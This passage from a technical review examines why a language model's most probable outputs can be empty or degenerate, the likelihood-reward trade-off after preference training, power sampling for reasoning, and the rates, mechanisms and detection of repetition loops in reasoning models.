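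$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N} > \frac{\varepsilon}{M}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{1}{1 + N/M}.$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, the most probable translation is good as long as the noise stays below one third, which is easy. But the abstract of a scientific paper might have a hundred places where two wordings are equally good, which makes $2^{100}$ good abstracts. With 10 bad outputs, the noise must then stay below $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If just one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad output is about $10^{17}$ times as probable as any particular good one, but a user who sampled from this model would get a bad abstract only once in a trillion attempts.

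This explains why the problem is worst for open-ended prompts. The number of good answers grows exponentially with their length and the freedom the prompt allows, and each one becomes correspondingly less probable. The probability of an empty output would have to fall just as fast to stay below theirs. In a Chinese-English translation model that Yoshida and colleagues also searched, it fell only moderately as source sentences got longer, so an empty output was more often the most probable one for longer sentences.

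The LLaMA results follow the same pattern. The base model's non-empty modes were mostly for factual questions with one answer, such as the name of Google's email service. The tuned models had empty modes mainly for questions like "how would you start explaining mathematics to kids?", while Alpaca's mode for "What is C++?" was a real answer. Earlier translation experiments that Yoshida and colleagues cite also provide some evidence that noise itself plays a role. Search produced more bad outputs after researchers added training pairs whose "translation" was a copy of the source.

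The opposite kind of noise hurts sampling but leaves the mode intact. If each word in a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelled, a sample will contain ten errors on average and will have none only about once in 37,000 attempts ($0.9^{100}$). The mode has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Greedy decoding would avoid these errors too, and it would also avoid an empty output whose probability is one in a trillion. Avoiding both kinds of noise may be part of why greedy decoding works well in chat models even when their modes are bad.

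The argument shows only that a perfect model can have a bad mode, which doesn't mean that real models are close to perfect. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on five-sentence stories, 28.7% of the modes were empty, and the model gave the empty output a probability of about 4 or 5 in 10,000. Yoshida and colleagues attribute this to model error, because the stories are clean data, and suspect that fine-tuning did not fully overwrite what GPT-2 had learned about where texts end. The same could be true of Alpaca and Guanaco, whose training data always contained full responses. A mode can also be unrepresentative without any noise, as in Meister and colleagues' example of a biased coin, where the most probable sequence of flips is all heads.

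### What lies beneath an empty mode

If only a few bad outputs are more probable than the good ones, excluding them should make a good output the most probable. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with the translation model and the story model by searching for the most probable output of a fixed length. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output of any length was empty. The most probable four-token output was "Four people died", and the most probable twelve-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

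Very short modes were sometimes incomplete, but longer ones were nearly always fluent and relevant. All 30 randomly chosen story endings were grammatical and fitted the story. So in these models, high probability and good quality go together once the empty output is excluded.

But the exact searches covered outputs of at most 12 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for a loop. GPT-2's looping texts of 200 tokens were far more probable than human text of that length, so the most probable 200-token output of a base model could well be a loop. Fixing the length would not prevent this, because it only removes the advantage that shorter outputs have.

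For the base LLaMA, Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate method that can exclude several faults at once. They scored 14,000 of LLaMA's outputs with a reward model, trained a classifier to predict from the beginning of an output whether it would score well, and added that prediction to the score that beam search uses to rank partial texts. On 248 Dolly prompts, human raters preferred the guided output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam search output 30.5% of the time. Even when ordinary beam search gave a non-empty answer, the reward model scored the guided output higher in 59.9% of cases and lower in 19%. A base model therefore assigns fairly high probability to some reasonable answers. But the classifier was trained on general quality scores, so it may have done more than remove degenerate outputs.

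A narrow beam search can produce good answers from a tuned model whose most probable output is empty, so good results from beam search do not show that the most probable output is good. Beam search can return an empty output only if it keeps that output among its few candidates at the first step. In Guanaco, the end-of-answer token typically has a probability of 1 in 400,000 at that step, so a beam of width 5 or 10 would probably drop it immediately. A very wide beam may do worse because it could keep the empty output.

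### Likelihood and reward after preference training

A user will probably never see the mode, the single most probable output. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) instead examines the outputs that preference-trained models actually produce. It measures their likelihood under the reference model, which is the model before preference training, and their quality by the reward model's score.

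Their derivation starts from the optimum of RLHF, where $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \pi^*(y) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \ln Z.$$

If we draw $N$ texts from $\pi^*$, the average of $-\ln \pi^*(y)$ approaches the entropy $H(\pi^*)$ as $N$ grows. Averaging the equation over the texts therefore gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i) + \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(y_i) \approx \ln Z - H(\pi^*).$$

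The right-hand side does not depend on which texts are sampled. So if one large batch of texts has an average log-probability 2 nats higher than another, its average reward should be about $2\beta$ lower, or 0.2 lower at $\beta = 0.1$.

The result requires the entropy and the variance of $\ln \pi^*(y)$ to be finite, and Tan and colleagues prove that they are for Transformer models. The chance that a batch differs from the constant by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the variance divided by $N\varepsilon^2$. If the log-probabilities of single texts have a standard deviation of 20 nats, at least 95% of batches of 2,000 texts will be within 2 nats of the constant. The model must also have reached the optimum for the reward. If it hasn't, the equation still holds for the reward that the model's probabilities imply, but not necessarily for the actual reward model's scores.

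Tan and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama-2-7B trained with RLHF to be helpful. They sampled 2,000 responses with each of 25 settings (five sampling methods, each at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5), then resampled many large batches from each set. The correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93 across batches, but the correlation across individual responses was *positive*, at 0.38. They identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, where a relation between two quantities reverses when groups are compared instead of individuals. A single response that is more probable under the reference model tends to have a higher reward, but a setting that produces more probable responses gets a lower average reward.

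The equation does not fully explain this reversal. If we drew many batches from one unchanged model, both averages would settle near fixed values, and the small remaining differences would have the same correlation as the individual responses. The negative correlation must therefore come mostly from differences between the 25 settings. But changing the temperature changes both the distribution of the texts and the constant, so the theorem does not strictly cover such comparisons. Tan and colleagues argue that restricting the tuned model's choices amounts to restricting the reference model's, but only for a simplified case. The figure of −0.93 also rests on 25 sets of responses, no matter how many batches are drawn from them.

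The correlation was even stronger, at −0.97, for a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO. That test is less informative because DPO has no separate reward model, so the reward comes from the ratio of a response's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. A response that is more probable under the reference model therefore gets a lower reward by definition, unless its probability under the tuned model rises as well.

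It is also unclear whether readers would notice the trade-off. Higher temperatures gave higher average rewards, but a person reading text sampled at temperature 1.5 might not agree with the reward model. The result is a good reason not to judge a preference-trained model by how probable its text is under the reference model. However, it gives little information about the tuned model's own likelihood, which combines reward with probability under the reference model and is high when either or both are high.

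### Where more probable answers are better

There is better evidence in mathematics and programming that likelihood is a useful guide to quality. Karan and Du (*Reasoning with Sampling*, 2025) sampled complete answers in proportion to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer $y$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary sampling, and raising it shifts the samples towards the most probable answer.

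This differs from lowering the temperature, which changes each token choice separately. In the weather example, $\alpha = 4$ raises the probability of the mode, "fine" with a full stop, from 36% to 74%. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 1/4 would start with "very" 84% of the time and produce the mode only 16% of the time. A low temperature favours "very" because it is the more probable first word, even though its probability is then split between three endings.

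Sampling exactly from $p^\alpha$ would require the probability of every possible output, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and chooses randomly between the old and new versions, favouring the more probable text. After ten attempts, it moves to the next block. On the mathematics problems, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The comparison below uses $\alpha = 4$ and also includes copies of the models trained on mathematics with GRPO.

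| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sampling from $p^4$ | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

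Answers with a higher likelihood under the two Qwen base models, or under the already instruction-tuned Phi, were clearly more often correct. A low temperature alone accounts for much of the gain, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After GRPO, that model's answers also lay where the *base* model's likelihood per token was highest, so reinforcement learning had moved it towards answers that were already probable under the base model.

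The most probable answer is not necessarily the best, as Karan and Du note. In their experiments, accuracy peaked when the exponent $\alpha$ was 4, although it changed little above 2. Their sampler probably also works better because it never gets close to the most probable output. Suppose a base model gives the empty output a probability of 1 in 10,000 and no full solution more than $e^{-100}$. Exact sampling from $p^4$ would then return an empty answer practically every time. The algorithm avoids this because it starts from an ordinary solution and rewrites it only a limited number of times. Its mathematics answers averaged 679 tokens, slightly longer than the base model's 600. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) likewise points out that this kind of sampling favours shorter answers because they have a higher total probability.

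Later work extends the result to tuned models. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* got its best results, 78.4% in mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and concludes that the method helps only if the model is already fairly good at the task. Choosing one answer from several ordinary samples often worked as well or better. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained models to produce answers in proportion to a power of their probability, without the repeated rewriting. This added 4.4 points in mathematics to a model already trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Lowering that model's temperature gave no improvement. The probability of a whole answer can therefore contain useful information that the separate token choices do not.

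The benefit seems to disappear on harder problems with longer solutions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 base models. On the same set of 500 mathematics problems, the method scored only 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.6. On AIME, a much harder competition, they tested the Qwen3 models with up to 8,192 tokens per answer and found no consistent gain. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 16.67% of the 2024 problems with the method, compared with 20.00% for both ordinary sampling and greedy decoding.

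On AIME, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Pushing a recent base model towards more probable text therefore still makes it loop more often, at least when the text is long. This looks like the likelihood trap found in GPT-2, though in much longer outputs.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also examined where the base model's most probable token is the wrong choice. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and then let the untrained base model write solutions, intervening only where the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of the tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the accuracy was as follows:

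| Who chooses the token where the top choices differ | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base model alone) | 10.00% |
| Nobody, but the answer starts with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Base model's top choice, after the same opening | 14.74% |
| Trained model's top choice | 18.44% |
| Trained model writes everything | 19.32% |

Taking the base model's most probable token at these points helped only slightly, while taking the trained model's most probable token recovered nearly the whole gain. So the base model's likelihood is a good guide at most positions but a poor one at a few that matter a lot. This also supports the view that post-training improves greedy text partly by changing which tokens are most probable, not just by raising the probability of tokens that already ranked first.

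### The modes of current chat models

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches only on models with up to 7 billion parameters, none of which had preference training. They say they lacked the resources to search the largest public models. Their results therefore don't show whether the most probable outputs of current chat models are good.

The formula for the RLHF optimum gives a rough idea of what preference training could achieve. Suppose the reference model gives the empty output a probability of 1 in 400,000, which is a log-probability of −12.9 nats, and gives its best real answer −50 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the real answer becomes more probable than the empty output if its reward is at least 3.7 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means that about 98% of raters prefer it to no answer, which is quite plausible. A longer answer at −200 nats would need a reward 18.7 higher, which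 is implausible. At $\beta = 0.01$, though, the longer answer would need a reward only 1.9 higher, which corresponds to a preference of 87%.

In practice, training may leave the empty response as the most probable output. A model that learns from its own samples would produce an empty response about once in 400,000 attempts, so a training run with 100,000 responses would probably contain none. Training could then make the empty response less likely only indirectly, by changing the model's behaviour on other responses. It could also make good answers more likely, but a 200-token answer is more probable than the empty response only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.94.

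With an open model, part of this is easy to check without an exact search. One pass through the model gives the probability of ending the answer immediately, and adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the greedy answer gives that answer's log-probability. If the empty output is more probable, the greedy answer is not the mode. If the greedy answer is more probable, the mode is at least not empty, though it could still be a copied phrase or some other short output. The condition is much stricter for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. For an output of 5,000 tokens to be more probable than the same empty output, the typical token would need a probability of more than 0.997.

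## Repetition loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model often generates thousands of tokens in its chain of thought as it tries an approach, checks it and starts again. A loop therefore has far more chances to start than in a short chat answer. Greedy decoding is usually acceptable for chat, but it makes many reasoning models repeat the same text until they reach the token limit.

### Loop rates on competition mathematics

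In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted a response as looping if any 30-gram occurred in it at least 20 times.

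Most of the nine models were made by distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) on text from a larger one (the teacher). The R1-Distill models were trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, and the OpenThinker3 models on text from QwQ-32B, which is also one of the nine. The table gives the share of responses that loop at temperature 0, and the share under a stricter rule that requires 60 occurrences.

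| Model | 20 occurrences | 60 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

All nine models loop under greedy decoding, and within each family the smaller models loop more. The order within each family is the same under the stricter rule. A much looser rule, ten occurrences of a 10-gram, would flag 49% of QwQ-32B's responses. But when the researchers read responses that only this rule had flagged, nearly all were harmless, such as solutions that kept using the same formula.

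Looping fell as the temperature rose, as it had in GPT-2. Most models also looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeatedly announced it, with lines like "We'll produce answer in plain text." Smaller models and students again looped more on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, so the pattern is not limited to mathematics.

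Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, ordinary chat models from the same families, looped very little on these problems, even though Pipis and colleagues counted only ten occurrences of the same text as a loop for these models because their answers are shorter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did loop, but less than the corresponding reasoning models. Size can't explain these differences, so the training on long chains of thought probably does. Such text contains a lot of restating and backtracking, which gives a model many opportunities to return to an earlier point.

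Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning after a light round of reinforcement learning, and its loop rate is two points higher. This is a small test of how reinforcement learning affects looping, since it compares only one pair of models, and nothing suggests that the training targeted loops.

Pipis and colleagues' main conclusion is that errors in learning cause the looping, because student models loop more than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of its responses, but would do so in only about 4% if it had learned the distribution of its teacher, QwQ-32B, perfectly. This is convincing, but "errors in learning" is a broad explanation. A student trains on its teacher's text and never on its own, a weakness of maximum likelihood training that Welleck and colleagues pointed out. It may therefore match the teacher closely on the teacher's text and still loop when its own chain of thought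 becomes unusual.

### When the right step is hard to learn

One of the two mechanisms that Pipis and colleagues propose starts with a student model that can't identify the correct next step. Suppose that at a certain kind of point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate the problem 30% of the time. There are five possible next steps, each correct in a fifth of the problems. Out of 1,000 such points in the training data, 300 continue with a restatement and 140 with each of the five steps. The student can't match steps to problems, so it can only learn these overall frequencies and gives the correct step a probability of 0.14 and the restatement 0.30.

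Under greedy decoding, the teacher model would take the correct step, but the student model restates the problem, reaches a similar point, and restates the problem again.

Their Proposition 3.1 states this for $n$ equally common situations. In each, the training data contains a different hard action with probability $1-p$ and the same easy action with probability $p$. A learner that can't distinguish the situations has to use one set of probabilities $q$ for all of them, so its average loss is

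$$-p \ln q_0 - (1-p)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i,$$

where $q_0$ belongs to the easy action and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ to the hard ones. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the loss is then lowest when each equals its weight in the formula:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

Training leaves the model with probability $p$ on a single easy action and splits the remaining $1-p$ evenly among $n$ indistinguishable actions that would make progress. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy action when $p > (1-p)/n$. At $p = 0.3$, three alternatives are enough, since each has a probability of 0.7/3, or about 0.23. The easy action causes a loop only if it leads back to an earlier point, as restating and backtracking do. Pipis and colleagues call the result risk aversion, though it comes from how the probability is divided and not from a preference for safety.

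To test this, they trained small Transformers from scratch on star graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a root. Five separate paths lead away from the root, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives a list of all the connections in random order, with randomly labelled nodes, and has to write a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

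Only the choice at the root is difficult, because everywhere else a single connection leads onward. Earlier work found that Transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn this choice on such graphs. A perfect learner would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. The trained model, with about 85 million parameters, often alternated between the start and the root instead, and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random.

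When the researchers shortened the paths, which makes the choice at the root easier to learn, the loops vanished and accuracy was almost perfect. The jump back to the start was just as common in this training data as before, so an easy jump back causes loops only when the correct choice at the root is hard to learn.

A higher temperature stops the loops in this task without correcting the student's probabilities. Sampling from them leaves the root in 70% of visits, but only one in five of those departures is in the right direction. The researchers measured the effect of these errors in a variant where the training walks sometimes tried a wrong path before turning back. At temperature 1, the model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and the model reached the goal within the token limit 72.25% of the time. The real students also wrote longer responses than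 their teacher at high temperatures, even after the loops had mostly gone.

### Mistakes that come back

The other mechanism can cause loops even without a hard choice. In a second version of the star-graph task, the training walks choose one of the five paths at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if the goal isn't there, so each path's ideal probability at the root is 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by only around 0.05, but it tended to favour the same path at every visit. Greedy decoding turns a slight preference into a fixed choice, so the model kept following one or two paths. With greedy decoding, it found the goal in 44.43% of cases and visited its most frequent path 11.84 times on average. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99%.

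The model's top choice at the root was the same at 80.46% of consecutive visits, and its second choice was the same at 60.29%. Copying its previous choice can't fully explain this, because greedy decoding never follows the second choice. The errors themselves therefore seem to persist through the walk.

Errors are less clearly essential to this version of the task. Even if each of the five paths had a probability of exactly 0.2, greedy decoding with a fixed rule for breaking ties would choose the same path every time. The training data matters at least as much as errors, because it doesn't make a path less likely after it has been tried. When Pipis and colleagues changed the walks to lower the probability of each path already tried by 0.1, greedy decoding never repeated a path and always found the goal.

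The two mechanisms can also combine. In a graph with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. After the model tries a wrong path and comes back, it can distinguish that path from the others and assigns it the training probability of 0.125. It still can't distinguish the other nine from each other, so it splits the remaining 0.875 equally among them, giving each about 0.097. The failed path is therefore the most probable single choice. Greedy decoding succeeded in 15.0% of these cases, and sampling at temperature 1 succeeded in 79.8%.

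A loop also becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, through the same self-reinforcement seen in older models. Pipis and colleagues found that very little training data can cause this. They replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that alternated between start and root forever. The model's first steps hardly changed, but once it had gone back and forth a few times, the probability of going back again climbed from about 0.3 towards 1. In the basic version of the task at temperature 0.2, the altered data raised the average number of returns to the start from 6.16 to 33.52.

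(The numbers for star graphs come from a corrected version of the paper. The researchers had to retrain these small models because of a padding error, which did not affect the results for real reasoning models.)

### Two loops in a real model

The star-graph experiments show that both mechanisms can produce loops, but not that they cause the loops in real reasoning models. To investigate this, Pipis and colleagues examined two greedy responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B in detail.

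One problem randomly groups the letters A to L into six pairs, turns each pair into a two-letter word in alphabetical order, and asks for the probability that the last word in the sorted list contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, then endlessly repeated that a word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had both student and teacher continue from there with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They also drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 which contained an idea that would advance the solution. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

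The other problem involves eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The student made progress, but a mistake led it to a contradiction, and it started again and repeated the mistake several times. Starting from the first contradiction, the teacher corrected the error in every greedy continuation. Later the student got stuck listing sums of three digits, and the teacher also looped in all five attempts to continue the student's text. A model that seldom loops on its own can evidently get stuck when it continues another model's confused reasoning.

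These examples fit the proposed mechanisms well, especially the letter problem, where the student assigns very little probability to useful steps. But they are two responses from one model, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't list every step a real model could take or measure the probability of each.

### LoopBench

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) instead collected tasks that make loops likely. GPT-5 helped generate the 700 items in their benchmark, LoopBench, which has 100 items for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division, and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are Tower of Hanoi puzzles, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning, and logical paradoxes. Every prompt includes an instruction to work step by step and leave nothing out.

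The paper distinguishes number loops, in which a sequence of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total, from sentence loops, in which one or more whole sentences repeat. The main comparison used a temperature of 0.6 and a mild repetition penalty for open models, and default settings for commercial ones.

| Model | Number loops | Sentence loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 17.14% | 44.86% | 62.00% |
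| Phi-4-reasoning (reasoning) | 27.81% | 13.43% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 26.43% | 4.29% | 30.72% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 18.86% | 10.43% | 29.29% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.57% | 1.71% | 22.29% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.76% | 0.57% | 25.33% |
| Gemma-2-27B (base) | 13.52% | 2.05% | 15.57% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it (instruct) | 24.95% | 0.00% | 24.95% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.43% | 0.29% | 4.71% |
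| Claude Opus 4.1, no thinking | 6.71% | 0.00% | 6.71% |

Number loops appear in every kind of model. Gemma-2-27B has more of them after instruction tuning, but only at a temperature of 0.6. The instruct version's total was lower than the base model's at both 0.1 (15.14% against 24.86%) and 1.0 (5.71% against 15.14%), so this exception is weak evidence against the general finding that instruction tuning reduces repetition.

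Sentence loops occur mainly in reasoning models. At temperature 0.6, they appeared in 4% to 45% of outputs from open reasoning models and in less than 3% of those from every base and instruct model. A closer comparison is between the same commercial models with thinking on and off. Thinking increased sentence loops in all six pairs, though usually by less than one percentage point, and reduced number loops in five.

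The commercial models looped less than most open ones, but their rates varied widely. Duan and colleagues write that most commercial models other than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had number loops in more than 15% of cases, but their table shows rates that high for only four of the other eight entries. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had the highest total, at 23.43% with thinking.

Some of these number loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues set the threshold at 500 tokens because, they say, no item asks for more than 500 digits. However, one of their examples asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a model that follows the instructions has to write 700 zeros, which could count as a loop. The decimal expansion of a fraction like 1/193 also repeats, and continuing it for too long is a milder fault than getting stuck in a line of reasoning.

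Some of LoopBench's reasoning items have no solution. One asks for the shortest path through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9), where each move changes one coordinate by 1 and every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 is blocked, except the start and the goal. Each move changes the sum by 1, so every path must pass through a point with a sum of 3, and all those points are blocked. Another asks for a Tower of Hanoi solution in which the first two disks move only once each, which is also impossible. A model can finish such a task properly only by noticing that it has no solution. LoopBench therefore partly measures how models behave when they can't succeed, and its loop rates are far higher than those on ordinary tasks. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 7.50% of cases under the same settings.

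### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues find that larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size, and they attribute loops to the way models generate text rather than to limited capacity. Much of this disagreement disappears when we separate the two kinds of loop and compare models only within a family.

| Family and size | Number loops | Sentence loops |
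|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 17.14% | 44.86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | 19.14% | 37.14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 14.00% | 36.00% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 18.86% | 10.43% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 21.99% | 5.43% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26.43% | 4.29% |

In both families, the smallest model has the most sentence loops. This also holds at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, where the two larger sizes are about equal. The table in *Circular Reasoning* is therefore consistent with Pipis and colleagues on this point, regardless of the claims in the paper's text. Number loops don't follow this pattern, and in Qwen3 they become more common with size at all three temperatures, possibly because a larger model is more likely to carry a long calculation through to the repeating digits. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

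The difference in tasks therefore explains a good part of the conflict. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the problems rarely require writing hundreds of digits and will mostly produce loops in the reasoning. LoopBench includes both reasoning loops and number loops, and for Qwen3 the two trends nearly cancel out, with totals of 29.29%, 27.41% and 30.72%. For the R1-Distill-Qwen models, even the total falls as the models get larger, from 62% to 50%.

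Size also matters less than training when we compare different families. Pipis and colleagues found loops in 37% of responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but 4% of those from QwQ-32B, which is the same size. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a newer distilled model with only 8 billion parameters, had a total of 15.43% on LoopBench, the lowest of any open reasoning model at temperature 0.6. A comparison across all models will easily miss an effect of size within each family.

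Different decoding settings explain why the two papers report such different looping rates for the same problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 49% of AIME responses in Pipis and colleagues' tests, and in 16.66% in Duan and colleagues' tests at temperature 0.1. LoopBench's lowest setting is not quite greedy, and it includes a repetition penalty, which Pipis and colleagues deliberately left out. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so a single response changes the rate by 3.33 points, and these results are too coarse to show whether model size affects looping.

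The definitions probably matter less, because a loop that runs for many thousands of tokens satisfies both. However, Duan and colleagues would count a cycle of 100 digits that repeats six times, with one token per digit, as a number loop, while Pipis and colleagues require 20 occurrences. A long formula that recurs 20 times across a solution would count only for Pipis and colleagues.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses another definition, counting a loop whenever a model resumes its reasoning from a point that it had already recognised as wrong. This is close to the repeated mistakes that Pipis and colleagues describe. A substantial share of failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems contained such loops, under both greedy decoding and top-p sampling. The paper also finds fewer loops in larger models.

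Pipis and colleagues suggest that models of any size may loop when a problem is hard enough. This would fit their results and large models' loops on LoopBench's unsolvable items.

### How a loop starts and keeps going

Duan and colleagues also examined the internal states of two models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, around the start of a loop. They averaged the model's internal states over each sentence and used these averages to sort the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. The sequence of groups began to cycle before the text repeated word for word, which means the model was already going over the same ideas in different words.

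An example from Qwen3-32B shows how this can happen. In a puzzle with twelve people who either lie or tell the truth, the model found two valid solutions. It reasoned that such a puzzle normally has only one, concluded that it had made a mistake, checked again, and found the same two solutions. After a few rounds, it was also repeating the same wording.

Duan and colleagues call this situation an impasse, in which the model can neither find an answer nor stop. A model at an impasse tends to write many words such as "But" and "Wait", which many different continuations could plausibly follow. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, these words were most frequent just before the repetition started, when they also received an unusually large share of the model's attention. Duan and colleagues conclude that this attention drives the model into the loop. The comparison can't establish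 this cause, because a model stuck for some other reason would also write "Wait" more often. Number loops instead begin when a long run of periodic digits fills the recent text.

Duan and colleagues also attribute the persistence of loops to attention. When predicting the next token, these models attend mostly to the first tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern they describe as V-shaped. This is harmless in normal text, but once the recent tokens are all copies, the model bases its prediction mostly on them and produces another copy. The entropy of the next token drops to nearly zero, and the internal states become almost identical from one cycle to the next. This is a plausible account of how self-reinforcement works in long texts, but the researchers only observed the attention. A stronger test would be to change it during a loop and see whether the model stops repeating.

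If the ideas repeat before the words do, it should be possible to detect a sentence loop in advance. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the internal states of looping text from those of normal text. For each new sentence $i$, the classifier gives a score $x_i$, which is higher the more the sentence resembles looping text. A single high score means little, so they add up the scores with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

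$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r).$$

Here $r$ is the average score of normal text. Suppose $r$ is −2 and the alarm threshold is 10. A sentence with a score of −3 lowers the sum by 1, though never below zero, and a sentence with a score of 0 raises it by 2. Six consecutive sentences with a score of 0 therefore raise the sum from zero to 12. The alarm goes off only if the sum stays above the threshold for usually three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

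On eight reasoning models with greedy decoding, this method predicted 64% to 76% of sentence loops before they started. The average warning came 37 to 51 sentences, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, before the loop. So a detectable change often occurs well before the visible repetition.

The detector is less impressive as a practical alarm. It wrongly flags 24% to 34% of normal responses, according to Duan and colleagues' table, although they describe this rate as low. The test sets also contained about as many loops as normal responses, a much more favourable mix than in ordinary use. If 100 of 1,000 responses loop, a detector that catches 74% of the loops and wrongly flags 28% of the rest will raise 74 correct alarms and 252 false ones. A developer could therefore hardly use it to stop responses automatically, though it might be good enough to trigger a second check that takes little compute.

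Randomness does not reliably prevent loops on these tasks either. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the total for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 92.07% to 18.71%. For Phi-4-reasoning, the total fell only from 53.15% to 47.86%, because number loops nearly doubled, from 19.71% to 38.86%.

### Loop rates in newer models

Developers have begun to publish loop rates for their own models. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* gives the share of looping responses from a small reasoning model released in 2026 after each stage of its training:

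| Training stage | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | 15.74% |
| Instruction tuning | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.36% |

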